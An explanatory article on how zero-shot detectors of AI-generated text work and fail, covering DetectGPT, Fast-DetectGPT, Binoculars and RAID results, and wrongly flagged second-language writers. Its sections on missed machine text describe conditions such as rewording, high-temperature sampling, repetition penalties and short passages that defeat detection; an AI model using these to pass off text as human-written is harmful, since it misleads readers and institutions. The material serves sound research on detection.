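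Log-rank also crudely adjusts for context. A model's top choice has a surprisal of 0.15 bits if its probability is 0.9 and 4.3 bits if its probability is 0.05, but its rank is 1 in both cases. However, computing log-rank requires the model's full list of predictions, which companies that sell access to a model don't always provide.

According to *STADEE* (2023), one team got better results by sorting token ranks into 50 groups instead of GLTR's four. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) proposes a token-level version of burstiness, which can be calculated as the standard deviation of a text's token ranks divided by their mean.

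*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new detector and compared it with these simple scores. The comparison used five source models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Each model continued human texts from their first 30 tokens, then scored both the originals and its own versions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Score | News articles | Wikipedia paragraphs | Stories |
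|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each model scored its own output, which makes detection easier. The researchers also tried entropy, expecting machine text to have less of it. More often than not, machine text had slightly higher entropy, so they treated high entropy as the sign of a machine. This gave an AUROC of only 0.57 on news. The pattern later reversed with chatbots, and the same rule scored 0.27 on text from ChatGPT, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

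### DetectGPT and altered copies

A likelihood threshold holds every text to the same standard. DetectGPT instead compares each text with slightly altered copies of itself. Mitchell and colleagues' hypothesis was that small changes to machine text tend to make it less probable under the source model, while small changes to human text may make it more probable or less. The procedure is as follows:

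1. Hide random two-word stretches of the text until 15% of its words are hidden.
2. Have T5, a model trained to fill gaps, supply new words.
3. Repeat until there are about 100 altered copies.
4. Run the scoring model on the original and on every copy, and add up the surprisals in each.
5. Compare the original's total with the copies' average:

DetectGPT score = (mean total surprisal of copies − total surprisal of original) / standard deviation of the copies' totals

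Suppose a machine text has a total surprisal of 200 bits and four altered copies have 212, 208, 215 and 205. The copies average 210 bits with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the score is the 10-bit increase divided by 4.4, or about 2.3. A human text might total 260 bits, with copies at 255, 266, 262 and 257. Their mean is also 260, so the score is zero. The human text's higher surprisal doesn't directly affect its score, which depends on the change between the original and its copies.

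The paper's term for the signal is "probability curvature". If log-probability were the height of a landscape, with similar texts close together, machine text would tend to sit near hilltops, where a step in almost any direction leads down. In one dimension, the usual estimate of curvature at a point x is

curvature ≈ f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x), for a small step h with its square divided out

This value is negative at a hilltop, where both neighbours are lower than x. Reversing its sign and halving it gives the height at x minus the average height of its neighbours. This is the numerator of the DetectGPT score, with T5's copies as the neighbours. Mitchell and colleagues show that the same holds approximately when the landscape has many dimensions.

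It is less obvious why generated text should sit near hilltops, because a model that samples at random doesn't search for the most probable text. The divergence term from the previous section partly explains this. T5's replacements follow T5's probabilities, so on average they are less probable under the source model than the words it generated. In a human text, neither the original words nor the replacements came from the source model, so swapping them has no consistent effect on the text's probability. Mitchell and colleagues similarly compare the signal to an accidental watermark, because the model assigns a higher probability to one phrasing where a person would see several as equally good.

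DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and text type. On news generated by GPT-NeoX, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best simple score. Its AUROC stayed above 0.8 when Mitchell and colleagues replaced nearly a quarter of the machine text with words generated by T5 to imitate a person's revisions.

The gain depended on having the source model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not offer for ChatGPT. The method also took a lot of computation, because accuracy kept improving up to about 100 copies, and each copy required a run of T5 and a run of the scoring model.

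### Fast-DetectGPT and the alternatives at each token

Much of that computation is needed because changing one word changes the context of every word after it, so the scoring model has to process each altered copy again. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving the text unchanged and comparing each token only with the alternatives at that position.

The information is already there after one run. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a text begins with "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11, with the remainder spread over other tokens. Whichever token comes next, the detector can work out how surprising a typical choice would have been:

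expected surprisal at a position = −Σ q(candidate) × log₂ p(candidate)

Here p is the scoring model and q is the model that supplies the alternatives, which can be the same one. Summing over the whole text gives the score:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (total expected surprisal − total surprisal of text) / √(total variance of the alternatives' surprisal)

Bao and colleagues first estimated these sums by sampling 10,000 alternatives for every token. They then found that summing over the model's entire vocabulary gave almost identical accuracy and ran about 10% faster.

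Suppose a single model fills both roles, and at each of four positions the candidate tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the expected surprisal is 1.5 bits and the variance is 0.25. Over four tokens, the expected surprisal totals 6 bits and the variance totals 1. A text that uses the most likely token at every position has a total surprisal of 4 bits and scores (6 − 4)/1 = 2, while a text that uses it at only two positions has a total of 6 bits and scores zero.

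The score grows with length if the pattern continues. At 36 tokens instead of four, the difference is nine times as large but the square root of the variance is only three times as large, so the first text would score 6. Bao and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as passages got longer.

When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, the expected surprisal is the model's entropy, so the formula's numerator is entropy minus surprisal. Researchers had tried these two statistics separately for years, but they work much better together. As derived in the previous section, text sampled without restriction from the scoring model has an average surprisal equal to that model's entropy, so it should score about zero. Bao and colleagues found that human news articles scored about zero and machine versions about 3. The machine text was therefore more predictable than unrestricted sampling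 would make it, which a low temperature or truncation could cause. Bao and colleagues attribute the effect to models' preference for probable tokens and leave the theory to later work.

The saving in time was enormous. On news articles from five source models, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours, on one graphics processor. Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds, about 340 times less. It was also more accurate:

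| Detector | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Log-rank | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

These AUROC figures come from two sets of conditions. The open models scored their own text, and the human texts were news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bao and colleagues had to score with a much smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, and answers to biomedical questions replaced the Wikipedia paragraphs. DetectGPT did worse than a plain likelihood threshold on the ChatGPT and GPT-4 tests. It no longer had access to the source model, and chatbot tuning had probably made the text more predictable to any model.

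At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories. Catching 89% of GPT-4's stories raised the false positive rate to nearly 10%. The method also requires the scoring model's probabilities for every possible next token. *Glimpse* estimates the missing probabilities so that the method can work with commercial models that reveal only the few highest.

### The capybara problem

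All of these detectors score a text without seeing the prompt behind it. Hans and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two prompts. A model given "1, 2, 3," will probably continue "4, 5, 6", which has very low perplexity. They also asked GPT-4, "Can you write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist?", and it produced a paragraph about Dr. Capy Cosmos, who studies black holes.

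Anyone who has read the question expects the word "capybara" in the answer, but a detector scores the answer alone, where a capybara in an observatory is unexpected. If "capybara" has a probability of 1/2 with the prompt and 1/65,536 without it, its surprisal rises from 1 bit to 16. In a 100-token answer, that one word adds 0.15 bits to the log-perplexity, and the words that follow from the odd premise add more. The capybara paragraph had a log-perplexity of 2.20 under Falcon, the model Hans and colleagues used for scoring, which is well above their averages for both human and machine text. A perplexity threshold would have classified it as human. DetectGPT also misclassified it as human, with a score of 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17, and GPTZero gave a 49.71% probability that it was machine-generated.

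### How Binoculars adjusts for the missing prompt

The Binoculars detector estimates how surprising machine-generated text would be in the same unusual context, then compares the paragraph with that estimate. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct, which must divide text into the same tokens. Falcon-7B-Instruct computes the text's log-perplexity.

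Now imagine that Falcon-7B chose the next token at each position, after the same preceding text. If it gives the candidates probabilities q and the scoring model gives them probabilities p, the scoring model's average surprisal at Falcon-7B's choice would be −Σ q(candidate) × log p(candidate). Averaging this over all N positions gives what Hans and colleagues call the log cross-perplexity:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ over positions Σ over candidates q(candidate) × log p(candidate)

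Both quantities are average surprisals under the same scoring model. One is for the words in the text, the other for the words a second model would have put there. The score divides the first by the second:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Suppose that at one position Falcon-7B gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the scoring model gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their surprisals under the scoring model are 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average of these surprisals, weighted by Falcon-7B's probabilities, is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.75 bits. The ratio at that position is the surprisal of the token in the text divided by this average. It is 1/1.75, or about 0.57, for the second candidate and 2/1.75, or about 1.14, for either of the others. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ratio because the units cancel.

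Human text averages a score of about 1. The detector flags a text when its score is below 0.901. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, which together with its log-perplexity of 2.20 implies a log cross-perplexity of

2.20 / 0.73 ≈ 3.0

The paragraph was surprising, with a log-perplexity of 2.20, but a second model's choices in the same places would have been more surprising, with a log cross-perplexity of 3.0. Binoculars divides the first number by the second to get a score of 0.73, and labels the paragraph as machine-generated because the score is below the threshold of 0.901. If the log-perplexity had been the same but the log cross-perplexity had been below about 2.44, the score would have been above the threshold and the paragraph would have passed as human.

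Binoculars corrects for the prompt only indirectly, since it never recovers it. When "capybara" first appears, all 16 bits of its surprisal count toward the log-perplexity. The cross-perplexity at that position doesn't change, because it depends on the models' predictions rather than the word that actually appears. The correction comes later, when the odd context makes both models less certain and raises the expected surprisal of the text that follows. It should therefore work better for a text that develops a strange premise than for one that only mentions a rare name.

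Fast-DetectGPT also compares a text's surprisal with its expected surprisal. In the shared notation Wang and colleagues use for both detectors, Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the surprisal from the expected surprisal, while Binoculars divides the surprisal by the expected surprisal. For the capybara paragraph, the difference is about 0.8 per token and the ratio is 0.73. A text with a surprisal of 0.7 and an expected surprisal of 1.5 has the same difference but a ratio of 0.47, so the two detectors can rank texts differently. Fast-DetectGPT also divides by the spread of the alternatives, but Wang and colleagues found that removing this step had almost no effect.

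Scoring a text requires running each Falcon model once and summing over the vocabulary at every token. Using Falcon-7B for both roles was only slightly less accurate than using the pair.

### Why Hans and colleagues preferred a low false positive rate to AUROC

The main test of Binoculars used three existing collections of news articles, student essays and creative writing, along with versions generated by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). At a false positive rate of 0.01%, Binoculars detected over 90% of the machine texts in each collection, even though it had not been trained on ChatGPT's output.

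The same collections show why Hans and colleagues distrusted AUROC. They also tested Falcon's perplexity alone:

| Texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, Binoculars | Caught at 0.01%, perplexity | Caught at 0.01%, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86% | 93% |
| News | 0.99 | 1.00 | 65% | 95% |
| Student essays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 78% | 98% |

Perplexity and Binoculars have practically equal AUROC scores. But when the threshold allows almost no false accusations, perplexity misses 35% of the machine-generated news, while Binoculars misses 5%. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody should use because they would flag a large share of innocent writers.

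The false positive rate of 0.01% is more precise than the data can support. The news collection had 2,500 human texts, so even one false positive would be a rate of 0.04%. The result is therefore the share of machine texts caught with a threshold strict enough to flag none of the human ones. That is a good result, but it can't establish that the detector would flag only one human text in 10,000. Hans and colleagues chose the general threshold of 0.901 for overall accuracy on their reference collections, not for a particular false positive rate.

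With that threshold, Binoculars caught 92% of GPT-3's answers and about 90% of GPT-4's in Open Orca, a public collection of varied requests and responses. Asking a Llama 2 chatbot to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only one percentage point. But in March 2024, Hans and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 each generate new answers to 129 of the Open Orca requests. Binoculars caught 125 of Gemini's answers and only 54 (42%) of GPT-4's. The two GPT-4 results are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that a detection rate measured on one sample of a model's text may not hold for another.

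### RAID, a common test

By then, each new detector came with its own test texts, which made the published figures difficult to compare, so Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a shared benchmark, *RAID*. They took about 15,000 human documents from eight domains: research abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia. For each document, they had 11 models write a counterpart from its title, using up to four ways of picking tokens. They then made altered versions with 11 kinds of attack, such as misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases. The collection has more than 6 million texts.

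Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 5% of the human texts would be false positives. The table gives the share of unaltered machine texts that three zero-shot detectors caught. Mistral and MPT appear both as base models and as chatbots.

| Source model | GLTR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 74% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 82% | 94% | 98% |
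| Mistral 7B, chat | 75% | 81% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 49% | 58% | 62% |
| MPT 30B, chat | 53% | 57% | 71% |
| MPT 30B, base | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| All 11 models | 63% | 74% | 80% |

The detectors rank in the order they were invented, and Binoculars also did best when the permitted false positive rate was very low. Fast-DetectGPT could not get its false positive rate below 0.88% at any threshold. Originality, a commercial detector, did best overall, at 85%.

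Detection rates vary more between source models than between detectors. Perplexity accounts for part of this. Measured with GPT-2 XL, mean perplexity was 21.2 for human texts, 9.3 for ChatGPT's and 66.9 for the MPT base model's, so MPT's output was less predictable than human writing. Some of the open models' texts were also generated with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. The penalty reduced detection by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars caught every text by GPT-4 at its most predictable setting, but only 0.1% of those by Mistral with random sampling and the penalty. Comparing a text with a second model's predictions helps when the subject is unusual, but detection still depends on the source model having favoured likely words.

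### Luminol-AIDetect and shuffled text

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, April 2026) goes back to altering the text, but in a way that takes less compute than T5. La Cava and Tagarelli reasoned that language models are good at making each sentence follow from the last, so shuffling the sentences should damage machine text more than human text. The detector shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the paragraph has only one sentence. It then uses a single model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, to measure the perplexity before and after.

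From those two numbers, the detector can calculate five features: their sum, difference, ratio, the logarithm of the ratio and the percentage change. For news in RAID, shuffling raised the mean perplexity of machine texts from 4.4 to 66.0, and of human texts only from 13.0 to 16.7. For each feature, La Cava and Tagarelli fitted one curve to human texts and another to machine texts, showing how common each value is. A new text gets a machine probability from each feature it uses:

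probability of machine = height of machine curve / (height of machine curve + height of human curve)

If the curves have heights of 0.06 and 0.02 at the text's value, the probability is 0.75. The detector then takes a vote across the features. It can also be set to give no verdict when the text's value would be rare under both curves.

The method runs one fairly small model twice and doesn't sum over the vocabulary, so it takes less compute than Binoculars. La Cava and Tagarelli fitted the curves separately for each domain, on texts labelled as human or GPT-3, and the user has to know which domain a new text belongs to. The method is therefore zero-shot only in a loose sense, although they call it zero-shot.

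On unaltered RAID texts, averaged over the eight domains, they report these error rates:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Log-rank | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Luminol-AIDetect's two figures come from different groups of settings. La Cava and Tagarelli used one group to minimize false positives and the other to minimize misses, so a user would have to choose between them. The other rows can't be compared with the earlier RAID results, because the test conditions must have been very different. Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars missed 20% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones, but here it misses 1.7% while flagging 0.5%. On altered machine texts, Luminol-AIDetect missed 9.4% on average, compared with 22% for Binoculars.

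The shuffling signal has a more basic problem. Every human document in the test data is a single paragraph, whereas GPT-3's news articles average almost ten paragraphs of little more than one sentence each. The procedure therefore shuffles whole sentences in the human news and individual words in most of the machine news. Scrambled words are far less predictable than reordered sentences, no matter who wrote them, so differences in line breaks may explain much of the jump from 4.4 to 66.0.

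Research abstracts provide a check because GPT-3 also wrote those as single paragraphs. When GPT-Neo scored the abstracts, the typical ratio of shuffled to original perplexity was nearly the same for human and machine text, but it differed when GPT-2 scored them. The sum of the two perplexities still separated human from machine text well, but that sum mostly reflects plain perplexity. A fairer test would remove all paragraph breaks before shuffling.

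### What the scores compare

These detectors all compare a text with what a language model would write, or with patterns typical of a model's writing. They calculate a score from tokens and probabilities, without any information about the author. The same paragraph therefore gets the same score whether a student or a chatbot wrote it, and a writer's earlier work doesn't affect the result.

Hans and colleagues describe their score as a prediction of how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. Because people can also write text that a model could have written, they tested the score on essays by second-language writers and famous passages as well as ordinary prose.

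## When do these detectors miss machine text?

A detector misses a machine text when the text's score falls on the human side of the threshold. Scores can shift that way when the text is short, when a person has rewritten part of it, or when it comes from a model the detector hasn't been tested on. These conditions often occur together, as when a student asks a new chatbot for two paragraphs and then rewrites one of them.

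### Unknown source models

Many companies keep their chatbots' models closed, so detectors have to score the text with a different model from the one that wrote it. This mismatch makes machine text look less predictable.

Bao and colleagues tested DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT on text from five open models. When GPT-Neo-2.7B scored every text in place of the model that wrote it, average AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.87 for DetectGPT and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Fast-DetectGPT. These averages slightly understate the loss because GPT-Neo was one of the five source models.

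Such averages can hide large differences between source models. In *kNNProxy* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on DetectRL, a benchmark with realistic edits and writing errors, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across four source models. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), Binoculars scored 99.8 out of 100 on text from ChatGLM and 61 on text from Dolly, both early open chatbots.

Detectors can also miss machine text when the scoring model handles its language poorly. La Cava and Tagarelli tested Binoculars on news articles in 18 languages. It missed 0.3% of the machine texts in English, 24% in Spanish, 76% in German and all of them in Russian. They attribute this to the scoring models splitting text in other languages into many small fragments, which makes the probabilities less stable.

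### Short texts

A perplexity score is an average over tokens, and an average of a few tokens is noisy. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give the typical error as

error of the average = σ / √(ρ × n)

Here n is the number of tokens and σ measures how much surprisal varies from token to token. The correction ρ, between 0 and 1, is needed because neighbouring tokens are related and so carry less information than independent ones. Janga and Zhan's simulation used a ρ of about 0.54.

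Suppose that human text averages 4 bits per token, machine text averages 3.5, and σ is 3 bits for both. With that ρ, the error is 0.82 bits for 25 tokens, 0.41 for 100 and 0.20 for 400. Four times as much text halves the error. At 25 tokens, the error is larger than the half-bit gap between human and machine text.

The same reasoning gives the length a detector needs:

tokens needed = (1/ρ) × [(a × σ of human text + b × σ of machine text) / gap]²

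The numbers a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the user will accept. For a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 80%, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the detector in the example needs about 410 tokens. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% raises this to about 670. Halving the gap while keeping the false positive rate at 5% raises it to about 1,650, because the gap is squared.

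Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors. They used two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to generate short passages on topics from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews. They cut the human and machine texts to the same lengths and set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the share of machine texts the detectors caught.

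| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 21% | 29% |
| 200 | 36% | 59% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood did no better than flagging texts at random. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts, although they tested nothing longer than 200. Part of the jump for Binoculars between 100 and 200 tokens may come from a larger share of product reviews, on which it did best, because few of the news articles were long enough for the 200-token test.

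A threshold set on long texts may also be wrong for short ones. When Janga and Zhan applied their 200-token thresholds to 10-token human texts, Binoculars flagged 29% of them and log-likelihood flagged 1%. The average Binoculars score of human text was the same at every length, but scores were noisier on short texts, so more of them crossed the threshold. With log-likelihood, short texts of both kinds look more human because the first tokens of any text have little context and are hard to predict. Log-likelihood therefore misses more machine text when the texts are short.

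Other studies found that far fewer tokens were enough. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), the benefit of extra length tapered off at 75 to 100 tokens, but the source models scored their own text, which widens the gap. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports a similar levelling off, though factual text needed more tokens. The effect of length also depends on the sampling method. A survey, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), cites an experiment in which cutting texts from 256 words to 64 reduced accuracy by 10% for nucleus sampling and by less than 1% for top-k sampling. This fits the formula, since top-k sampling with a small k usually leaves a wider gap.

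More tokens don't always help. In one test in *When Less is More* (2026), detection improved by more than 15% when the detector kept only 40% of the tokens, discarding those where the scoring model's predictions were most confident. Such tokens can make human and machine text harder to tell apart, but discarding them makes the average noisier.

### More random sampling

Temperatures above 1 make machine text less predictable. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. The average surprisal, measured with the original probabilities, rises from 1.5 bits to 1.59. With a real vocabulary the effect is much larger, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens become more likely.

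Sampling at a high temperature undermines Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as well as plain perplexity, because it raises a text's surprisal above the expected level that those two detectors use for comparison.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested 37 sampling settings. For each setting, they used Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, to generate a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts from RAID. They scored the texts with the same model and its instruction-tuned version, which should favour the detectors. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3.

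| Setting | Perplexity | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 likeliest tokens | 73.7 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means that when Binoculars compared a human text with a machine text, it ranked the human one as more machine-like 98% of the time. The machine texts scored so consistently higher that a second threshold for unusually high scores could catch many of them. A reader might catch them too, because high temperatures often produced nonsense.

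Instruction tuning limits how much the sampling method can affect detection. In Janga and Zhan's 200-token chatbot texts, log-likelihood detected 45% of those generated by always choosing the most likely token and 28% of those generated with nucleus sampling. Binoculars detected about 60% and 58%, respectively.

### Mixed authorship

If a person writes part of a document and a machine writes the rest, the document's log-perplexity is a weighted average of the two parts. Suppose the human sentences average 4 bits per token and the machine sentences 3. A document that is 30% human then averages 3.3 bits, which is 0.7 bits below a fully human document instead of 1. By the length formula, the detector would need about twice as many tokens as it would for a fully machine-generated document. A single score also can't show which parts a machine generated.

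*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tested detectors on machine text after replacing 5% to 50% of it at random. Averaged over these rates, Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.79, and log-likelihood's fell from 0.87 to 0.43. An AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, so the altered text must often have been less predictable than ordinary human writing. A person's edits would normally fit the context better and hurt detection less. Limiting the influence of extreme values brought Binoculars back to 0.95, which suggests that a few very surprising tokens caused most of the loss.

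These detectors can also miss text that a person wrote and a model reworded. In *A Metric-Driven Evaluation of Rephrased and Generated Texts*, Antipova and Horban scored 500 research abstracts with GPT-2 and found a mean perplexity of 48.0. After two models rephrased the abstracts, the means were 46.5 and 44.6, compared with 24.7 and 17.5 when the same models wrote abstracts from the titles alone. Burstiness was a better signal for one of the models, Phi-3-Mini, whose rephrasing reduced it from 5.8 to 2.2. Newer detectors also perform poorly on such texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found a median AUROC of 0.67 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT on abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions.

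More generally, rewriting machine text can raise its perplexity and lower detection rates.

### Text written in response to instructions

Many early tests had a model continue the opening of a human text, but people usually give a chatbot instructions. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues gave OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct the same human openings with and without an instruction about what to write. Adding the instruction reduced Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

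A further test used small Qwen3.5-2B models to score instructed text from five source models. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both apply a correction meant to improve on plain likelihood, but here it lowered the average from 0.77 to 0.60 for Binoculars and 0.59 for Fast-DetectGPT.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the baseline, which in both detectors is the text's cross-entropy, the surprisal expected if a second model had chosen the words. The detectors compare the text's actual surprisal with this baseline. Instructions lowered the cross-entropy of machine text but hardly changed its surprisal. The figures below, in bits per token, are invented to show the effect.

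| Text | Surprisal | Cross-entropy | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Machine, without instruction | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Machine, with instruction | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Surprisal alone separates human from machine text equally well with or without the instruction. But Fast-DetectGPT uses the difference between surprisal and its expected value, and Binoculars uses the ratio of surprisal to cross-entropy. With the instruction, both measures come close to their values for human text. The capybara paragraph was the opposite case, because its odd subject raised the cross-entropy.

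Cross-entropy has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the second model + divergence between the two models

It can therefore fall because the second model has become more certain or because the two models agree more closely. Both happened on one set of news articles. Closer agreement was the main cause on another news collection and on Wikipedia articles from WikiText. The drop came mainly from greater certainty on a second Wikipedia collection and on answers to general questions. For stories, surprisal rose instead, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the hidden prompts leading to more varied stories.

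Detectors that generate new text for comparison failed for a different reason. DNA-GPT cuts a text short, has a model write new endings and checks how closely they match the original. Without the instruction, the new endings differ from the original whether a person or a model wrote it. DNA-GPT's average AUROC was 0.45. LastDE, which scores a text by how likelihood changes through it, had an AUROC of 0.76. LastDE++ adjusts the LastDE score using newly generated text, and its AUROC was 0.46.

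Two-model detectors regained much of their accuracy when they had access to the source model. On the four source models that Wang and colleagues could pair with a base version, Binoculars' average score rose from 0.57 to 0.90. The Implicit Reward Model detector, which also compares a tuned model with its base version, scored highest at 0.92. The source model assigns its own text very high probabilities and the base model assigns lower ones, so the two models' scores differ again. Fast-DetectGPT improved less, from 0.56 to 0.76, and stayed below likelihood, which scored 0.84, mostly because it scored only 0.47 on Gemma 4. DNA-GPT reached 0.71, still without access to the instruction.

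### Why other tests found better results

Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also wrote in response to prompts in the 2024 tests by Hans and colleagues, where Binoculars caught over 90% of its texts. One obvious difference is that those tests used the Falcon-7B pair as scoring models.

Wang and colleagues tried other scoring models on the text from OLMo-3.1-32B. A month later, *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) compared three scoring models on the RAID and EvoBench benchmarks. The table gives average AUROC.

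| Texts | Scoring models | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemma 4 31B | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Ministral 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| EvoBench and RAID | Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| EvoBench and RAID | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
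| EvoBench and RAID | Falcon-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

On identical texts, replacing Qwen with Falcon raised Binoculars' score by 0.31 and reversed its ranking against likelihood. The failure therefore depends on the pair of scoring models as well as on the instructed text. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B's training for reasoning and instructions changed the probabilities these detectors rely on, but they did not test this. The problem also occurs with Llama. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026), likelihood scored 77 out of 100 and Fast-DetectGPT scored 60 with the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the scoring model.

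The source models and the texts matter nearly as much. With Qwen3.5-2B scoring, Binoculars' average ranged from 0.44 on text from OLMo-3-7B to 0.72 on text from Mistral Small 4. Across collections, it ranged from 0.45 on biomedical answers of about 33 tokens to 0.71 on stories. These differences overlap, so adding them together would overstate their combined effect.

Which detector ranks higher can also depend on the measure. On RAID with Qwen3-8B, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.72 for Binoculars. But at a false positive rate of 5%, likelihood caught only 8% of machine texts, while Binoculars caught 37%. A user who wants to avoid false accusations would therefore choose Binoculars here.

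Even with the Falcon pair, Binoculars has done much worse in recent tests than in those from 2024. It caught 59% of Janga and Zhan's 200-token machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, a far looser threshold than Hans and colleagues used. Both tests used the same scoring models and prompted text, so the difference probably comes from the source models, text length and subject matter. La Cava and Tagarelli reported very low error rates for Binoculars on RAID, which are hard to reconcile with other results. Jiang and colleagues also used RAID, with Falcon scoring and only instruction-tuned source models, and Binoculars missed about a third of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

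Detectors can miss machine text even with a better scoring model. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested 14 combinations of detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and models from five families on social media posts about disasters. The posts were often only a sentence or two long. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training wrote the machine posts from facts in real ones. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every combination. With a threshold set for few false positives, the best combination caught 3.6% of the machine posts.

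## Which writers are wrongly flagged, and why?

A false positive is a text that a person wrote but a detector flags as machine-generated. A perplexity threshold flags the most predictable texts, so people who write more predictably than average are wrongly flagged more often. Researchers have mostly studied people writing in a second language, who may be one such group.

### The TOEFL essays

The concern goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven public detectors on two sets of human essays in March 2023. The detectors included GPTZero, Originality.AI and a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognize GPT-2's output. One set contained 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, all from a Chinese educational forum and dating from 2020 or earlier. The other contained 88 essays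 by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14) from a public dataset for automated grading research.

The table shows the average share of essays the detectors flagged before and after ChatGPT changed the essays' word choice.

| Essays | Flagged as written | ChatGPT's change | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61% | vocabulary closer to a native speaker's | 12% |
| US eighth grade | 5% | simpler vocabulary | 57% |

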